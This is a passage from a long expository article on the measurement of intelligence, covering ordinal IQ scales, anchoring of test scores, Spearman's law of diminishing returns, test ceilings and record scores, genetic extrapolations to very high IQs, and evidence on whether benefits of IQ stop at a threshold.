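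The stretch has to be exactly flat, though. Suppose the last two outcomes are 16 and 16.2. The curve looks nearly level between 130 and 145, but if 145 became 130.5, the last step would be as steep as the one before it. Claims that there is "almost no further benefit per point", or that the line becomes less steep above an IQ of 120, therefore depend on the units, just as claims of diminishing returns do. Researchers can never show that a gain is exactly zero, but they can put a limit on it without using any units of ability. They might find that people at the level of the best one in 740 earn at most 500 euros a year more than people at the level of the best one in 44.

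A peak followed by a decline also remains when the IQ scale is stretched or compressed. If the outcomes were 0, 10, 16 and 12, the third group would do best on every scale that keeps the groups in the same order.

Finally, researchers can compare how two outcomes bend. Suppose that the original figures of 0, 10, 16 and 20 are earnings above the average, in thousands of euros, and that the same four groups hold 0, 1, 3 and 8 patents per thousand people:

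| Step in IQ | Extra earnings (thousand euros) | Extra patents | Extra patents per thousand euros |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 to 115 | 10 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 115 to 130 | 6 | 2 | 0.33 |
| 130 to 145 | 4 | 5 | 1.25 |

The last column contains no units of ability, so relabelling the IQs does not change it. Patents curve upwards relative to earnings. On some scales both outcomes show diminishing returns and on others both show increasing returns, but no scale gives diminishing returns for patents without also giving them for earnings. Ordinal scores can therefore be used to check whether intelligence matters more at the top for inventing than for earning.

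Saying that returns to intelligence diminish requires an assumption about units, such as Jensen's assumption that intelligence follows a bell curve, or the assumption that equal steps in the log-odds of a right answer are equal steps in ability. Two people who make different assumptions can agree on every fact about test scores and earnings and still disagree about whether returns diminish.

### What "per IQ point" still tells us

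IQ points have a definite meaning as a measure of rarity, so a claim about returns per IQ point can be true or false in that sense. In the original example, moving from the top 16 percent of the population to the top 2.3 percent adds 6 to the outcome, and moving from there to the top 0.13 percent adds 4. These are facts about ranks, so they don't depend on what intelligence is.

Suppose an employer has to test about 6 applicants to find one with an IQ of 115 or more, 44 to find one with 130 or more, and 740 to find one with 145 or more. Going from the first level to the second takes 38 extra tests and brings a gain of about 6. Going from the second to the third takes about 700 extra tests and brings a gain of about 4. The returns to searching diminish sharply, and the employer can measure this because tests, unlike amounts of intelligence, are easy to count.

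But there are several ways to measure rarity, and they can give different answers. Using the same outcomes as before, the gains are:

| Outcome gained | From 100 to 115 | From 115 to 130 | From 130 to 145 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per IQ point | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| Per percentile | 0.29 | 0.44 | 1.87 |
| Per tenfold increase in rarity | 20 | 7.1 | 3.3 |

Returns diminish per IQ point and increase per percentile. Percentiles aren't a neutral scale, even though they are only ranks. Bond and Lang point out that a percentile scale is one more rescaling, which gives every step in rank the same value. Passing one percent of the population near the middle then counts as much as passing one percent at the very top, whereas the IQ scale gives many more points for the latter.

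### The units of the outcome

The curve also depends on how one measures the outcome. Suppose people at the four IQ levels earn 30,000, 40,000, 52,000 and 66,000 euros a year. Each step adds more euros than the last (10,000, then 12,000, then 14,000), so returns increase in euros. But the raises are 33, 30 and 27 percent, so returns diminish in percentage terms. Economists often analyse the logarithm of earnings, which treats equal percentage raises as equal steps, so they would report diminishing returns here.

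Some researchers use a person's rank in the earnings distribution instead. The four groups might stand at the 50th, 70th, 84th and 92nd percentiles, and the gains would be 20, 14 and 8 percentile points. Ranks cannot go above 100, so gains in rank must eventually become small, however fast earnings in euros grow.

Which of these measures to use depends on the question. A finance minister who wants to predict tax revenue needs euros. Someone who wants to know how much better off people are may prefer logarithms, on the common assumption that a 10 percent raise improves a rich person's life about as much as a poor person's. Anyone who knows the earnings can convert between the measures, as with the side and volume of a cube. The outcome axis is therefore much less troublesome than the ability axis, as long as everyone says which measure they mean.

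Many other outcomes have no such units. A judge may rate the creativity of a short story from 1 to 5, and a supervisor may rate an employee from "poor" to "excellent". The IQ scale and the outcome scale then both give only a ranking, and it no longer makes sense to compare how the curves for two outcomes bend. Researchers can still ask whether the outcome rises with ability, stays flat or falls.

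### Utility has the same problem

Economists faced this difficulty earlier with utility, their term for how well something satisfies a person's wants. Many 19th-century economists believed that each extra pound gives a person less utility than the one before. During the first half of the 20th century, most came to accept that ordinary choices show only the order of a person's preferences. If somebody prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water, the utilities could be 3, 2 and 1, or 100, 2 and 1. Bond and Lang write that test scores are ordinal "like utils", the imaginary units of utility.

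When economists plot utility against money, the horizontal axis has meaningful units, but the vertical axis only ranks. When they plot earnings against IQ, the horizontal axis is the one that only ranks. In both cases, stretching the ordinal axis unevenly can bend the curve in either direction.

In 1934 the economists John Hicks and R. G. D. Allen showed how to explain what people buy without measuring how much utility they get. They asked how much of one good a person would give up for a little more of another. Someone with one apple might trade five pears for a second apple, while someone with nine apples might trade only one pear for a tenth. Because apples and pears can be counted, this pattern stays the same whatever numbers are used to rank the person's preferences. The comparison of patents with earnings above works the same way, with ability in place of utility.

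Economists can get more than a ranking of preferences if they also look at choices between gambles. Suppose a woman doesn't mind whether she gets 40 euros for certain or tosses a coin for 100 euros or nothing. Under the theory John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944, the utility of 40 euros to her is then exactly halfway between the utility of nothing and that of 100. This scale has equal units, but only if people's choices between gambles follow certain rules, and experiments have found many choices that don't. The extra information comes from a new kind of observation and an assumption about what it means. Psychologists have no equally established procedure for putting intelligence on a scale with equal units.

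### Anchoring scores to later outcomes

Bond and Lang note that economists often convert ordinal utility into money, for instance by asking how much someone would need to receive to give up a good. Anchoring is a similar conversion for test scores. It measures ability by a later outcome that has real units, instead of using the test's own units. *The Econometrics of Early Childhood Human Capital and Investments* (Cunha, Nielsen and Williams, 2021) reviews how economists have handled test scores that lack equal units, and anchoring is one of the main methods.

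The version in Bond and Lang (2013), in *The Black-White Education-Scaled Test-Score Gap in Grades K-7*, is easy to follow. They replace each test score with the average number of years of schooling that children with that score eventually complete. If children who score 11 go on to complete 10.6 years on average, and children who score 12 complete 10.8, their anchored scores are 10.6 and 10.8. As a formula,

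A = E[S | T]

where T is the test score, S is the later outcome, and E[S | T] is the average outcome among people with that test score. A difference of 0.2 between two anchored scores now stands for 0.2 years of predicted schooling, wherever it is on the scale.

With this method, Bond and Lang found that the reading gap, whose growth had depended so much on the choice of scale, stayed at around 0.7 years of predicted schooling from kindergarten to seventh grade.

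Anchoring a score to an outcome cannot show whether returns diminish in that outcome. Children with an anchored score of 10.6 complete 10.6 years of school on average because researchers defined the score that way. A graph of schooling against anchored ability is therefore a straight line, whatever the shape of the original curve. Relabelling the IQs 0, 10, 16 and 20 in the first example did the same thing. Likewise, if a researcher anchored IQ to earnings, each extra unit of ability would correspond to the same increase in average earnings by definition.

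After anchoring ability to schooling, she could learn something from a second outcome by asking whether earnings rise more slowly at the top of that scale. Either answer would be about how earnings compare with schooling. The same earnings could show a different curve with a different anchor.

Measurement error is a further complication. People with very high scores have, on average, had some luck on the day, so their later outcomes are less exceptional than their scores. Bond and Lang compare this to baseball, where a player who is batting .410 after 100 attempts might be expected to finish the season at perhaps .335. When both true ability and luck follow a bell curve, the average true ability of people with a given score is

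β × score + (1 − β) × average score

where β is the share of the variance in scores that comes from true ability. If β is 0.9, people who score 145 have an average true level of 140.5.

If β is the same at all levels, errors make the curve less steep but keep a straight line straight. But a test may be less accurate at the top because it has too few hard questions. Scores there would depend more on luck, and a step of 15 points would stand for a smaller difference in true ability. Outcomes would then seem to level off even if equal steps in true ability always brought equal gains. Errors can also distort comparisons of groups. If Bond and Lang had not corrected for error, they would have found a gap that starts small and rises rapidly in the early school years.

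An anchored score is also a prediction, so it reflects whatever tends to accompany a given test result. A child with a low score in kindergarten may later attend worse schools, and the anchored score includes the effect of those schools as if it were part of the child's ability. Bond and Lang call this a fundamental limit of tying scores to an adult outcome. A curve of earnings against IQ has the same limit, since parents' money and contacts may also rise with IQ.

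Eric Nielsen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, adds that the makers of school tests choose questions to check mastery of a curriculum, and converting the total score into euros doesn't make those the right questions for predicting earnings. Moreno-Medina, Nielsen and Rodriguez (2026) have since weighted each question by how well it predicts a chosen outcome, using more than 3,500 questions and the adult earnings of former pupils in Texas. Unlike rescaling, this can change people's ranking, because some questions count for more than others. A flat stretch on the old scale might therefore not be flat on the new one, where people would be ranked in a different order.

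### Spearman's law of diminishing returns

Psychologists also use "diminishing returns" for a different claim. In 1927 Spearman proposed that mental abilities correlate less strongly among more able people. Someone who is bad at one kind of mental task is usually bad at the others, while someone who is very good at one may be only fairly good at the rest. His proposal is called Spearman's law of diminishing returns, or the ability differentiation hypothesis.

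*Diminishing returns as a function of the association between within-individual average performance* reports a typical result from a study of 10,535 Irish schoolchildren. Researchers divided the children into high and low scorers on a verbal reasoning test, then calculated how much of the variation in seven other tests a single common factor could account for. The factor accounted for 43.6 percent of the variation among the low scorers and 36.2 percent among the high scorers. When they divided the children by other tests, the gap was between 5 and 7 percentage points.

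Reviews mostly support the law. Blum and Holling (2017), in *Spearman's law of diminishing returns. A meta-analysis*, combined 408 studies from a century of research and found that tests correlate less, and reflect g less, as ability rises. The systematic review *Differentiation Hypotheses of Intelligence* (2022) selected 51 studies with sound methods and 264,300 participants, and these mostly supported the law in both children and adults. *The contribution of general intelligence to cognitive performance across the lifespan* (2025) found the effect at all ages among 4,129 people from the German norm samples of the Wechsler tests, and it was particularly large in young adults.

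Individual studies agree less than these averages suggest. Korneev, Krichevets and colleagues (2021), in *Sources of Artifacts in SLODR Detection*, point out that only slightly more than half of the studies in the 2017 meta-analysis directly confirmed the law. Arden and Plomin (2007), in *Scant evidence for Spearman's law of diminishing returns in middle childhood*, studied British twins aged 7 to 10 and converted their scores to a bell curve by rank before testing the law. The common factor was still stronger in the less able half at every age, but most of the differences were too small to rule out chance.

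The spacing of test scores may explain some of this disagreement. Korneev and colleagues simulated test results in which Spearman's law was false. They then slightly stretched the low scores and compressed the high ones, as a test with many easy questions and few hard ones would. A standard statistical method couldn't clearly distinguish these results from simulated results in which the law was true. They conclude that small changes of scale can hide a real effect or produce a false one.

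Tests can also look more closely related among low scorers for reasons other than Spearman's law. In *Diminishing returns as a function of disturbance*, Sorjonen and Melin (2020) found in a simulation that low motivation, illness or trouble with the language can produce this pattern if they affect some people more than others. A child who barely understands the instructions will do badly on every test, which makes the tests look closely related among low scorers. Spearman's law probably describes a real tendency in test results, given how often it appears, but it is uncertain how much comes from the way minds work and how much from the tests.

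Even if the law is correct, the return it concerns is a better score on a vocabulary or memory test, whereas the popular claim about IQs above 130 concerns earnings, discoveries or other achievements outside the testing room. *Differentiation in Cognitive Abilities Beyond g* describes the modern way to test the law, in which researchers check whether scores on each mental test rise more slowly as g increases.

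Spearman's law could be connected to diminishing benefits from IQ. According to *Do Cognitive–Achievement Relations Vary by General Ability Level?*, the law might imply that g is more closely related to school achievement among less able pupils, and narrower abilities such as working memory among more able ones. But a looser relationship need not mean a smaller benefit. Suppose that 15 extra IQ points go with 5,000 euros more in yearly earnings around both 100 and 140, and that individual earnings vary twice as widely around the average in the higher group. If IQs are equally spread out in both groups, IQ and earnings will correlate less in the higher one, even though 15 extra points go with the same increase in earnings.

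## Scores far above 130, and what an IQ of 200 would mean

Very high IQ scores have two separate problems. First, intelligence has no known unit, which is as true at 90 as at 190. Second, there are too few people at the top of the range to calibrate the tests well, and too few questions hard enough to tell those people apart. A publisher with enough money could partly fix the second problem, but the scores would still only rank people.

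### Too few people

The norm samples of the major tests contain around 2,000 people. If scores follow the normal curve, such a sample holds very few high scorers:

| IQ at or above | Expected number in a sample of 2,000 | Sample needed to find 100 such people |
|---|---|---|
| 130 | 45 | 4,400 |
| 145 | 2.7 | 74,000 |
| 160 | 0.06 | 3.2 million |
| 175 | 0.0006 | 350 million |

At 145, the norms depend on who happens to be in the sample. About one sample in 15 would contain nobody at that level, and one in seven would contain five or more. At 160, a publisher would have to test 16 samples of this size to expect to find one person.

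Tests for children have an additional problem because they compare each child with others of the same age, which makes each comparison group small. The fifth edition of the Wechsler Intelligence Scale for Children (WISC-V) has a norm sample of 2,200 children aged 6 to 16, or about 200 for each year of age. Four or five of those 200 would score 130 or more, and only about one year group in four would include anyone at 145 or above. Raiford, Courville and colleagues (2019) report in *Extended Norms* that just 16 of the 2,200 children reached 150 on any composite, a score that combines several subtests. The count is even that high only because they list fourteen composites, which gave each child many chances to reach 150. For any one composite, the normal curve gives about one child in the whole sample.

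### Too few hard questions

A test cannot distinguish between people whose ability is above its ceiling, the highest score it can give. *Use of the SB5 in the Assessment of High Abilities* (Ruf, 2003), a guide to the fifth edition of the Stanford-Binet test, describes a 17-year-old boy with an IQ of 146 who got the top scaled score of 19 on six of the ten subtests. Those six scores don't show how much further he could have gone.

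The top scores on most modern tests are between 150 and 160. Some publishers offer extended norms, additional tables for children who reach the top of the ordinary ones. The WISC-V tables raise the highest scaled score on a subtest from 19 to 28, and the highest composite to 210. The Stanford-Binet has an "Extended IQ" that goes up to 225.

A scaled score of 28 is six standard deviations above average, which corresponds to one child in a billion. Each WISC-V table applies to children born within four months of each other, and far fewer than a billion such children exist. A composite of 210 corresponds to one child in nine trillion.

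The tables also show that these large differences depend on only a few questions. On Matrix Reasoning, a child who has just turned six gets a scaled score of 19 for 21 right answers and 28 for 26. Those five extra answers move the child from a rarity of one in 740 to one in a billion. The score stops rising there, so a child with all 32 answers right also gets 28. Older children run out of questions at lower scaled scores. A ten-year-old who answers every question correctly on Figure Weights, a subtest about balancing pictured scales, gets only 22.

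To check the new norms, Raiford and colleagues used the scores of 108 highly gifted children whom specialists had already tested. The extended tables raised the overall IQ of about 43 percent of them, and the highest IQ in the group went from 156 to 162. The tables therefore separate some children who had looked equal, but nobody in this group scored in the top 48 points of the scale. Because specialists picked the children, their results cannot show how rare a given performance is, which is what an IQ is supposed to express.

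The highest scorers also have uneven scores across abilities. This group averaged 141 on verbal comprehension but only 113 on processing speed. Their ranking depends heavily on how much weight a test gives to speed.

Ruf distinguishes a high ceiling from a high range of available scores. A publisher can print a table that goes up to 225 without writing any harder questions. To raise the ceiling, testers need questions that some very able people get wrong.

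For children, such questions already exist in tests made for older people. Since the 1970s, researchers in the United States have given able 12- and 13-year-olds the SAT, which students normally take at about 17. Two children who answer nearly everything correctly on tests for their own grade can be hundreds of points apart on the SAT. Their SAT scores can rank them but can't be converted to IQs, because nobody has given the SAT to a representative sample of 12-year-olds. Adults at the ceiling can't be tested this way, because there is no older group whose tests they could take.

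### Luck among the highest scores

People with extremely high scores have usually had some luck on the test. About 14 times as many people have a true level of 155 as have a true level of 165. Since good and bad luck are equally common, a score of 160 is much more likely to come from someone at 155 who was lucky than from someone at 165 who was unlucky.

The size of this effect depends on the test's reliability, the β in the earlier formula for the average true ability of people with a given score. For a score of 160, that formula gives:

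| Reliability | Best estimate | Range with a 95 percent chance of containing the true level |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 157 | 151 to 163 |
| 0.90 | 154 | 145 to 163 |
| 0.80 | 148 | 136 to 160 |

For most test takers, the first row is realistic. The sample *WISC®-V Score Report* (2013) gives the overall IQ a standard error of 3 points, which implies a reliability of 1 − (3 ÷ 15)², or 0.96. But the child in that report has an IQ of 97, where the test has plenty of suitable questions. Near the ceiling, one careless mistake or lucky guess can move a score by several points. Terman pointed out in 1937 that errors grow as IQ rises. The last row is only a rough guide, because nobody knows whether 0.80 is the right figure for scores around 160, and the formula assumes that errors are equally large at every level.

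Errors of this size can make even the ranking of people doubtful at the top of the scale, and a ranking is the one thing an IQ score is meant to provide. If one person scores 160 and another 155, the chance that the second is actually more able is about 15 percent if the test's reliability is 0.95, and about a third if it is 0.80.

In the 1920s Terman selected California schoolchildren with IQs above 140 and followed them for decades. When his team retested 503 of them at high-school age, their IQs had fallen by an average of nine points, although their parents thought they were as bright as ever. Luck on the first test could explain the fall. This effect, called regression to the mean, would lower the average by nine points if the children had first averaged about 150 and the two tests correlated at 0.82. Some of the drop may have come from the test's ceiling instead, because a test hard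 enough for a bright eight-year-old can be too easy for the same child at 15.

### What became of the record scores

For several years the *Guinness Book of Records* listed the American columnist Marilyn vos Savant as the person with the highest IQ, at 228. On the modern scale, an IQ of 228 would correspond to one person in 140 quadrillion, which is about a million times the number of people who have ever lived.

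Her score was a ratio IQ, which is mental age divided by actual age, multiplied by 100. According to Macmillan, she took a test at age 10 and answered every question correctly, even those meant for adults, which gave her a mental age of 22 years and 11 months. Her IQ was therefore 229 if she had just turned 10, or 228 if she was a few weeks past her birthday. Since she made no mistakes, this was the highest score the test could give a child of her age. The same answers would have given her a score of 191 at age 12 and 153 at age 15.

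Guinness dropped its highest-IQ category in 1990. By then the record holders included people who had taken the Mega Test, an untimed set of very hard puzzles that an amateur test-maker wrote for people to solve at home. Such a test has a high ceiling, but its takers are volunteers who like hard puzzles, so their results cannot show how rare a score is in the general population.

Dolan (2026) reports in *What is the highest IQ ever recorded?* that psychometricians are just as sceptical of the IQ of 230 that websites often attribute to the mathematician Terence Tao. A more informative result is the 760 out of 800 he scored at age eight on the mathematics section of the SAT, a test for older students. The IQs quoted for Einstein and other historical figures are even less reliable, because they are estimates from biographies.

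Some childhood scores near 200 are well documented. The psychologist Leta Hollingworth spent 23 years looking for children in New York City with Stanford-Binet IQs of 180 or more and found twelve, according to *What does an IQ of 200 mean?* by the test company RIOT IQ. One of them, a girl she called J, reached a mental age of 20 within days of her tenth birthday, which gave her a ratio IQ of 200, and she had still not reached her limit on the test. On the modern scale, only one child in 20 million reaches 180, so if five million children had grown up in New York during those years, the most likely number at that level would have been zero.

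Very high ratio IQs are much more common than modern IQs of the same size. Ruf reproduces a table that converts scores from an older Stanford-Binet, which still used a modified ratio, into scores on the 2003 edition. An old score of 100 becomes 96 to 100, but an old 130 becomes 114 to 121 and an old 145 becomes 122 to 133.

A ratio IQ of 200 represents a different lead at different ages. The 2003 edition also reports Rasch-based scores, which, like the W scores of the Woodcock-Johnson test, put people of all ages on one scale. The average five-year-old scores 470 on it, the average ten-year-old 500 and the average 16-year-old about 510. A five-year-old who performs like the average ten-year-old has a ratio IQ of 200 and is 30 points ahead of the average five-year-old. At the same ratio IQ, an eight-year-old who performs like a 16-year-old is only about 18 points ahead of the average eight-year-old,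 and a ten-year-old who performs like a 20-year-old is between 10 and 15 points ahead of the average ten-year-old.

### IQ 200 as a statement about rarity

On the modern scale, an IQ of 200 is 6.67 standard deviations above average, which corresponds to one person in 76 billion. Demographers estimate that about 117 billion people (roughly 10¹¹) have ever been born, so one or two people in history would qualify. An IQ of 300 corresponds to about one person in 10⁴⁰. It therefore describes a rank in a population far larger than all the people who have ever been born, and it doesn't show which problems someone with that score could solve.

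Even the rarity is questionable, because it assumes that the normal curve holds far beyond the range where anyone has checked it. The logistic curve from the earlier table is nearly identical to the normal curve up to 130. On the logistic curve, however, a score of 200 would belong to one person in 180,000, and a score as rare as one in 76 billion would be 307.

Height shows how badly the normal curve can fail at the extremes. Robert Wadlow, an American who died in 1940, was 272 centimetres tall. If men average 175 centimetres with a standard deviation of 7, he was nearly 14 standard deviations above average, and on a height scale built like IQ he would score just over 300. Under a normal curve, a man that tall should practically never occur, but an overactive pituitary gland kept Wadlow growing. We can understand his height without these calculations because a ruler measures it directly,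 whereas we have no equivalent of a ruler for the intelligence of someone with an IQ of 300.

### Extrapolating from tests with natural units

In a 2025 online debate about using genetic technology to produce extremely intelligent children, one participant argued that it isn't clear what an IQ of 300 would mean. He also thought that skull size, the brain's energy supply and the speed of its chemical signals probably limit human intelligence, so people with IQs of 250, 300 and 10,000 would all be about the same. Another participant found this surprising, because brain volume accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in intelligence and he expected larger brains alone to take people well beyond the current range.

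Because IQ has no unit, IQ points cannot express how far someone is above everyone else, but this doesn't imply that nobody could be far above. The first participant accepted this and argued that engineers might well create a smarter person, who would then need a new scale.

His opponent replied that breeders can produce a maize plant with more protein than any other, and that standard deviations still usefully describe it. But protein is measured in grams. The first participant answered that IQ is more like the scale of mineral hardness, where a material that scratches all the others simply goes at the top.

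A third participant then suggested looking at mental tests that do have natural units, such as reaction time in milliseconds, the number of digits a person can repeat backwards, and vocabulary size. If researchers know how strongly such a test is related to g, they can calculate how well someone many standard deviations above average should do on it.

The numbers in this example are invented for illustration. If people could repeat 5 digits backwards on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 and a correlation with g of 0.5, each standard deviation of g would add 0.75 digits. If reaction time averaged 300 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 50 and a correlation with g of −0.3, each standard deviation of g would shorten it by 15 milliseconds, or about 5 percent.

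| IQ | Digits repeated backwards | Reaction time if each step saves 15 ms | Reaction time if each step saves 5 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 300 ms | 300 ms |
| 200 | 10 | 200 ms | 213 ms |
| 300 | 15 | 100 ms | 151 ms |
| 1,000 | 50 | −600 ms | 14 ms |

This is more useful than describing a score by its rarity, because people can picture and test an ability such as repeating 15 digits backwards. But the calculation gives impossible results when it is taken too far, as the last row shows. By one method, a person with an IQ of 1,000 presses the button more than half a second before the light comes on. By the other, she needs 14 milliseconds, which is too short for a signal to travel from the eye to the brain and on to the hand.

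The two reaction-time columns are nearly the same for ordinary people, so data from ordinary people hardly help in choosing between them. But someone who reacts in 151 milliseconds would have an IQ of 300 by one method and 249 by the other. A participant in the debate likewise wrote that one person's 250 could be another's 600, depending on how they extended the scale.

The method also assumes that the tests are related to g in the same way at every level. If Spearman's law is right, the relationship is weaker among very able people, and the gains should shrink. Repeating digits also matters less than abilities such as doing physics. Digit span doesn't show how well a person with an IQ of 300 would do physics, and physics has no natural unit like the digit or the millisecond.

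The participant who suggested reaction time and digit span also listed ways to write harder tests. Testers could give people 30 seconds for a problem that takes a very smart person half an hour, count the wrong guesses before a right answer, or build pattern puzzles from more and more rules. These methods would raise the test's ceiling and help rank extremely able people, if such people exist, but would not show how far apart they are in ability.

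### Adding up genes

The largest IQ figures come from genetics. In 2014 the physicist Stephen Hsu suggested that genetic engineering could in principle produce people about 100 standard deviations above average, which he described as more than 1,000 IQ points.

The arithmetic is simple if one assumes that many genes each have the same small effect. Start with the earlier example of 100 genes, where the average person has the favourable version of 50 and the standard deviation is 5. Someone with all 100 would be 50 genes above average. That is ten standard deviations, or an IQ of 250. For n genes, the average is n ÷ 2 and the standard deviation is √n ÷ 2, so a person with every favourable version is

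(n ÷ 2) ÷ (√n ÷ 2) = √n

standard deviations above average. With 10,000 genes, that makes 100 standard deviations and an IQ of 1,600. An IQ of 1,000 would take 8,000 favourable versions. The more genes are involved, the further the theoretical maximum is from the people who exist today.

Ordinary embryo selection would get nowhere near this. Parents who use in vitro fertilisation could have several embryos tested and choose the one with the highest predicted intelligence. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, a cost-benefit analysis based on the genetics of 2016 and 2017, puts the gain from choosing the best of 10 embryos at no more than 9 IQ points. This follows from an estimate that common genetic differences account for about a third of the variation in test scores. Only about half of that variation occurs between siblings, so the predictable part has a standard deviation of

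15 × √(0.33 ÷ 2) ≈ 6.1

points among the embryos of one couple. The best of 10 is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the middle, which gives 9.4 points. By the same calculation, the best of 100 embryos would gain about 15 points and the best of 1,000 about 20.

In *Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement*, Shulman and Bostrom (2014) expect embryo selection alone to have significant but probably not drastic effects over 50 years. They think large effects could build up over several generations, and eggs and sperm made from stem cells could enable very large changes. With these cells, a laboratory could breed one generation of embryos from another without waiting for anyone to grow up. Ten rounds that each added 9 IQ points would add 90 in total, if every round worked as well as the first.

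All of this assumes that the effects keep adding up outside the observed range. With 10,000 genes, nobody who has ever lived would have more than about 5,350 favourable versions, and the calculation extends the line to 10,000. Many different curves look straight over such a short stretch. Suppose the first standard deviation of favourable genes adds one unit of ability, and each one after that adds 5 percent less than the one before. The first three then add 2.85 units instead of 3, a difference that researchers could easily miss, but all 100 add only about 20 units instead of 100.

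The shortfall could also be much worse. Some gene variants may help only in combination with others, or do harm when too many occur together. But breeding offers good evidence that traits can move many standard deviations. Breeders have raised the oil content of maize far above that of any plant they started with, and have made chickens several times heavier than those of the 1950s, though these heavy chickens often have bad legs and weak hearts.

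Breeders can weigh maize and chickens, but intelligence has no comparable unit. The IQ of 1,600 in Hsu's calculation is a count of genes expressed as an IQ score. It isn't a rank, because there is no population in which to rank such a person. It measures an amount of ability only if equal numbers of genes add equal amounts of intelligence, and without a unit, researchers could not confirm that even within the normal range. Hsu wrote that it is unclear whether IQ scores have any meaning at this level, though he was confident that such a person would be more able than anyone who has ever lived. That weaker claim requires only that people can be ranked by ability, and it could be true even if the effect of each additional gene shrank considerably.

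In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom used a still larger number to show how little we could learn from such scores. He imagined learning that a future AI will have an IQ of 6,455. On the normal curve, the odds of a person scoring that high are one in a number about 39,000 digits long. He argued that we would still have no idea what the AI could do. It might not even have the general intelligence of an ordinary adult, since it could consist of special-purpose programs that are extremely good at IQ-test questions and not much else.

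## Whether the benefits of IQ stop at a threshold

In *Outliers* (2008), the journalist Malcolm Gladwell wrote that IQ above about 120 seems to bring no further measurable benefit in real life. This claim is stronger than diminishing returns, because it implies that people at 150 do no better on average than people at 120. Researchers can test it using only the rank order of IQ scores, since changing the spacing between scores would not change whether outcomes level off completely.

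### Where the claim comes from

The idea of a threshold began in research on creativity. In 1967 the American psychologist J. P. Guilford suggested that a high IQ is almost necessary for producing many varied ideas but doesn't guarantee it. Other researchers turned this into the "threshold hypothesis", which holds that creativity rises with intelligence up to an IQ of about 120, but little or not at all above that. Guilford rejected this version. Weiss, Steger and colleagues (2020), in *A Reappraisal of the Threshold Hypothesis of Creativity and Intelligence*, report that he and a colleague compared IQ with scores on 45 tests of producing ideas and found that the scores rose gradually with IQ, with no break.

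Other versions concern other outcomes. In 1985 the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton published a theory of leadership in which a person's influence over an average group peaks at an IQ of about 119 and then falls. The psychologist David Feldman put the limit nearer 150. In 1984 he compared 26 of Terman's Californian children who had scored above 180 with 26 picked at random from the whole group, which averaged about 150, and concluded that the extra points had made little difference to their lives. (These were old-style ratio IQs, which run much higher than modern ones.)

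Gladwell extended the threshold claim to success in general. He compared intelligence to height in basketball, where a player has to be tall enough, but beyond that other qualities matter more. He also cited Jensen for support, but Jensen made the weaker claim that returns diminish, with some benefit left at the top. As Antonakis, House and Simonton (2017) point out in *Can Super Smart Leaders Suffer From Too Much of a Good Thing?*, Jensen thought a 30-point difference matters more between 70 and 100 than between 130 and 160.

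### Four surveys of ordinary people

In *Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?*, Brown, Wai and Chabris (2021) tested the general claim on 48,558 people from four surveys that measured young people's mental ability and followed them into adulthood. The oldest survey began with people who finished high school in Wisconsin in 1957. Two began in the United States in 1979 and 1997, and the fourth follows people born in Britain in 1970. The outcomes included education, income, health, body weight, depression and social life.

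For each outcome, the researchers calculated R², the share of the differences between people that ability accounts for. A straight line gave average values between .002 and .256, so ability explained almost nothing about some outcomes and about a quarter of the differences in others. They then asked how much better a curve would fit. The usual way to find out is to add the square of ability to the equation:

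outcome = a + b × ability + c × ability²

If b is positive and c is negative, the outcome rises more and more slowly and eventually falls. If c is zero, the line is straight.

On average, the nonlinear terms raised R² by only .001. Nearly all the curves either were too slight to matter or did not reappear in other surveys or in later rounds of the same survey. Brown and colleagues found no outcome for which high ability was a drawback and no threshold above which it stopped helping.

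This is good evidence about most of the population, but the average of .001 is weaker evidence about the top, because few people there affect it. Suppose an outcome rises in a straight line with ability up to a certain IQ and then stops rising. The table shows how much R² would increase if a line that bends at that IQ replaced a straight one, assuming ability follows a normal curve.

| IQ at which the benefit stops | Expected number of people above it, out of 48,558 | Added R² if ability explains 25% of the outcome | Added R² if ability explains 10% |
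|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 24,300 | .067 | .027 |
| 120 | 4,400 | .007 | .003 |
| 130 | 1,100 | .0013 | .0005 |
| 145 | 66 | .00005 | .00002 |

A threshold at 100 would have been easy to detect. One at 120 should also have shown up for outcomes that depend strongly on ability, such as education, though perhaps not for those that barely depend on it. But if all benefits stopped at 130, even a curve with the right shape would explain only about .001 more of the variance than a straight line, an effect size that Brown and colleagues treat as negligible. A squared term would capture only about a quarter of that, because it bends the line everywhere instead of at one point.

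With about 275 people above 130 in each survey, a statistical test for a threshold at exactly that score could probably detect a complete stop in the outcomes most closely tied to ability. Each survey would have only about 16 people above 145, too few for any single survey to show whether the benefit had stopped there. If each standard deviation of ability adds 0.3 standard deviations to an outcome and the benefit continues, people above 145 should be about 0.3 standard deviations ahead of people between 130 and 145, but the margin of error with 16 people is about 0.5. These counts come from the normal curve and assume that each survey represents the population and that its IQ test had enough hard questions to separate the best scorers. To study the range above 145, researchers need samples picked for high ability or records of whole populations.

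*Does IQ predict outcomes only on the "left" side* (Erceg, Greenberg and Cobeta, 2024), a smaller online study, tested the essayist Nassim Nicholas Taleb's claim that IQ predicts outcomes mainly among people of below-average intelligence. The study divided participants into three groups, split at IQs of 92 and 108. The correlation between IQ and income was −0.04 in the lowest group, 0.01 in the middle and 0.08 in the highest, and school grades followed a similar pattern. Only participants' ratings of themselves as employees clearly fitted Taleb's claim, correlating with IQ at 0.46 in the lowest group and about 0.05 in the other two. These results count against a threshold near 100. But in the general population, only about one in 13 people with an IQ above 108 is above 130, so this study, too, tells us little about very high scores.

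### College grades and job performance

The question has practical consequences for employers and universities. NeoAcademic's blog post *Gladwell Was Wrong* (2011) explains that if a threshold exists, an employer who always hires the highest scorer turns away equally good applicants.

Earlier research on job performance found little sign of a threshold. Gladstone and Barrett (2023), in *Understanding the functional form of the relationship between childhood cognitive ability*, cite a meta-analysis in which only 5 to 6 percent of studies of ability and job performance showed a nonlinear relationship. At the customary 5 percent significance level, about that many would show one by chance if every true relationship were linear. But small studies also miss real nonlinear relationships. Antonakis and colleagues mention a 2013 study that found a nonlinear relationship between intelligence and pay.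 Its researchers suspected that earlier samples had been too small to detect one.

Arneson, Sackett and Beatty (2011), in *Ability-Performance Relationships in Education and Employment Settings*, made the same complaint about the top of the range in particular. They compared the "more is better" hypothesis, that performance keeps rising with ability, with the "good enough" hypothesis, that it levels off past a threshold.

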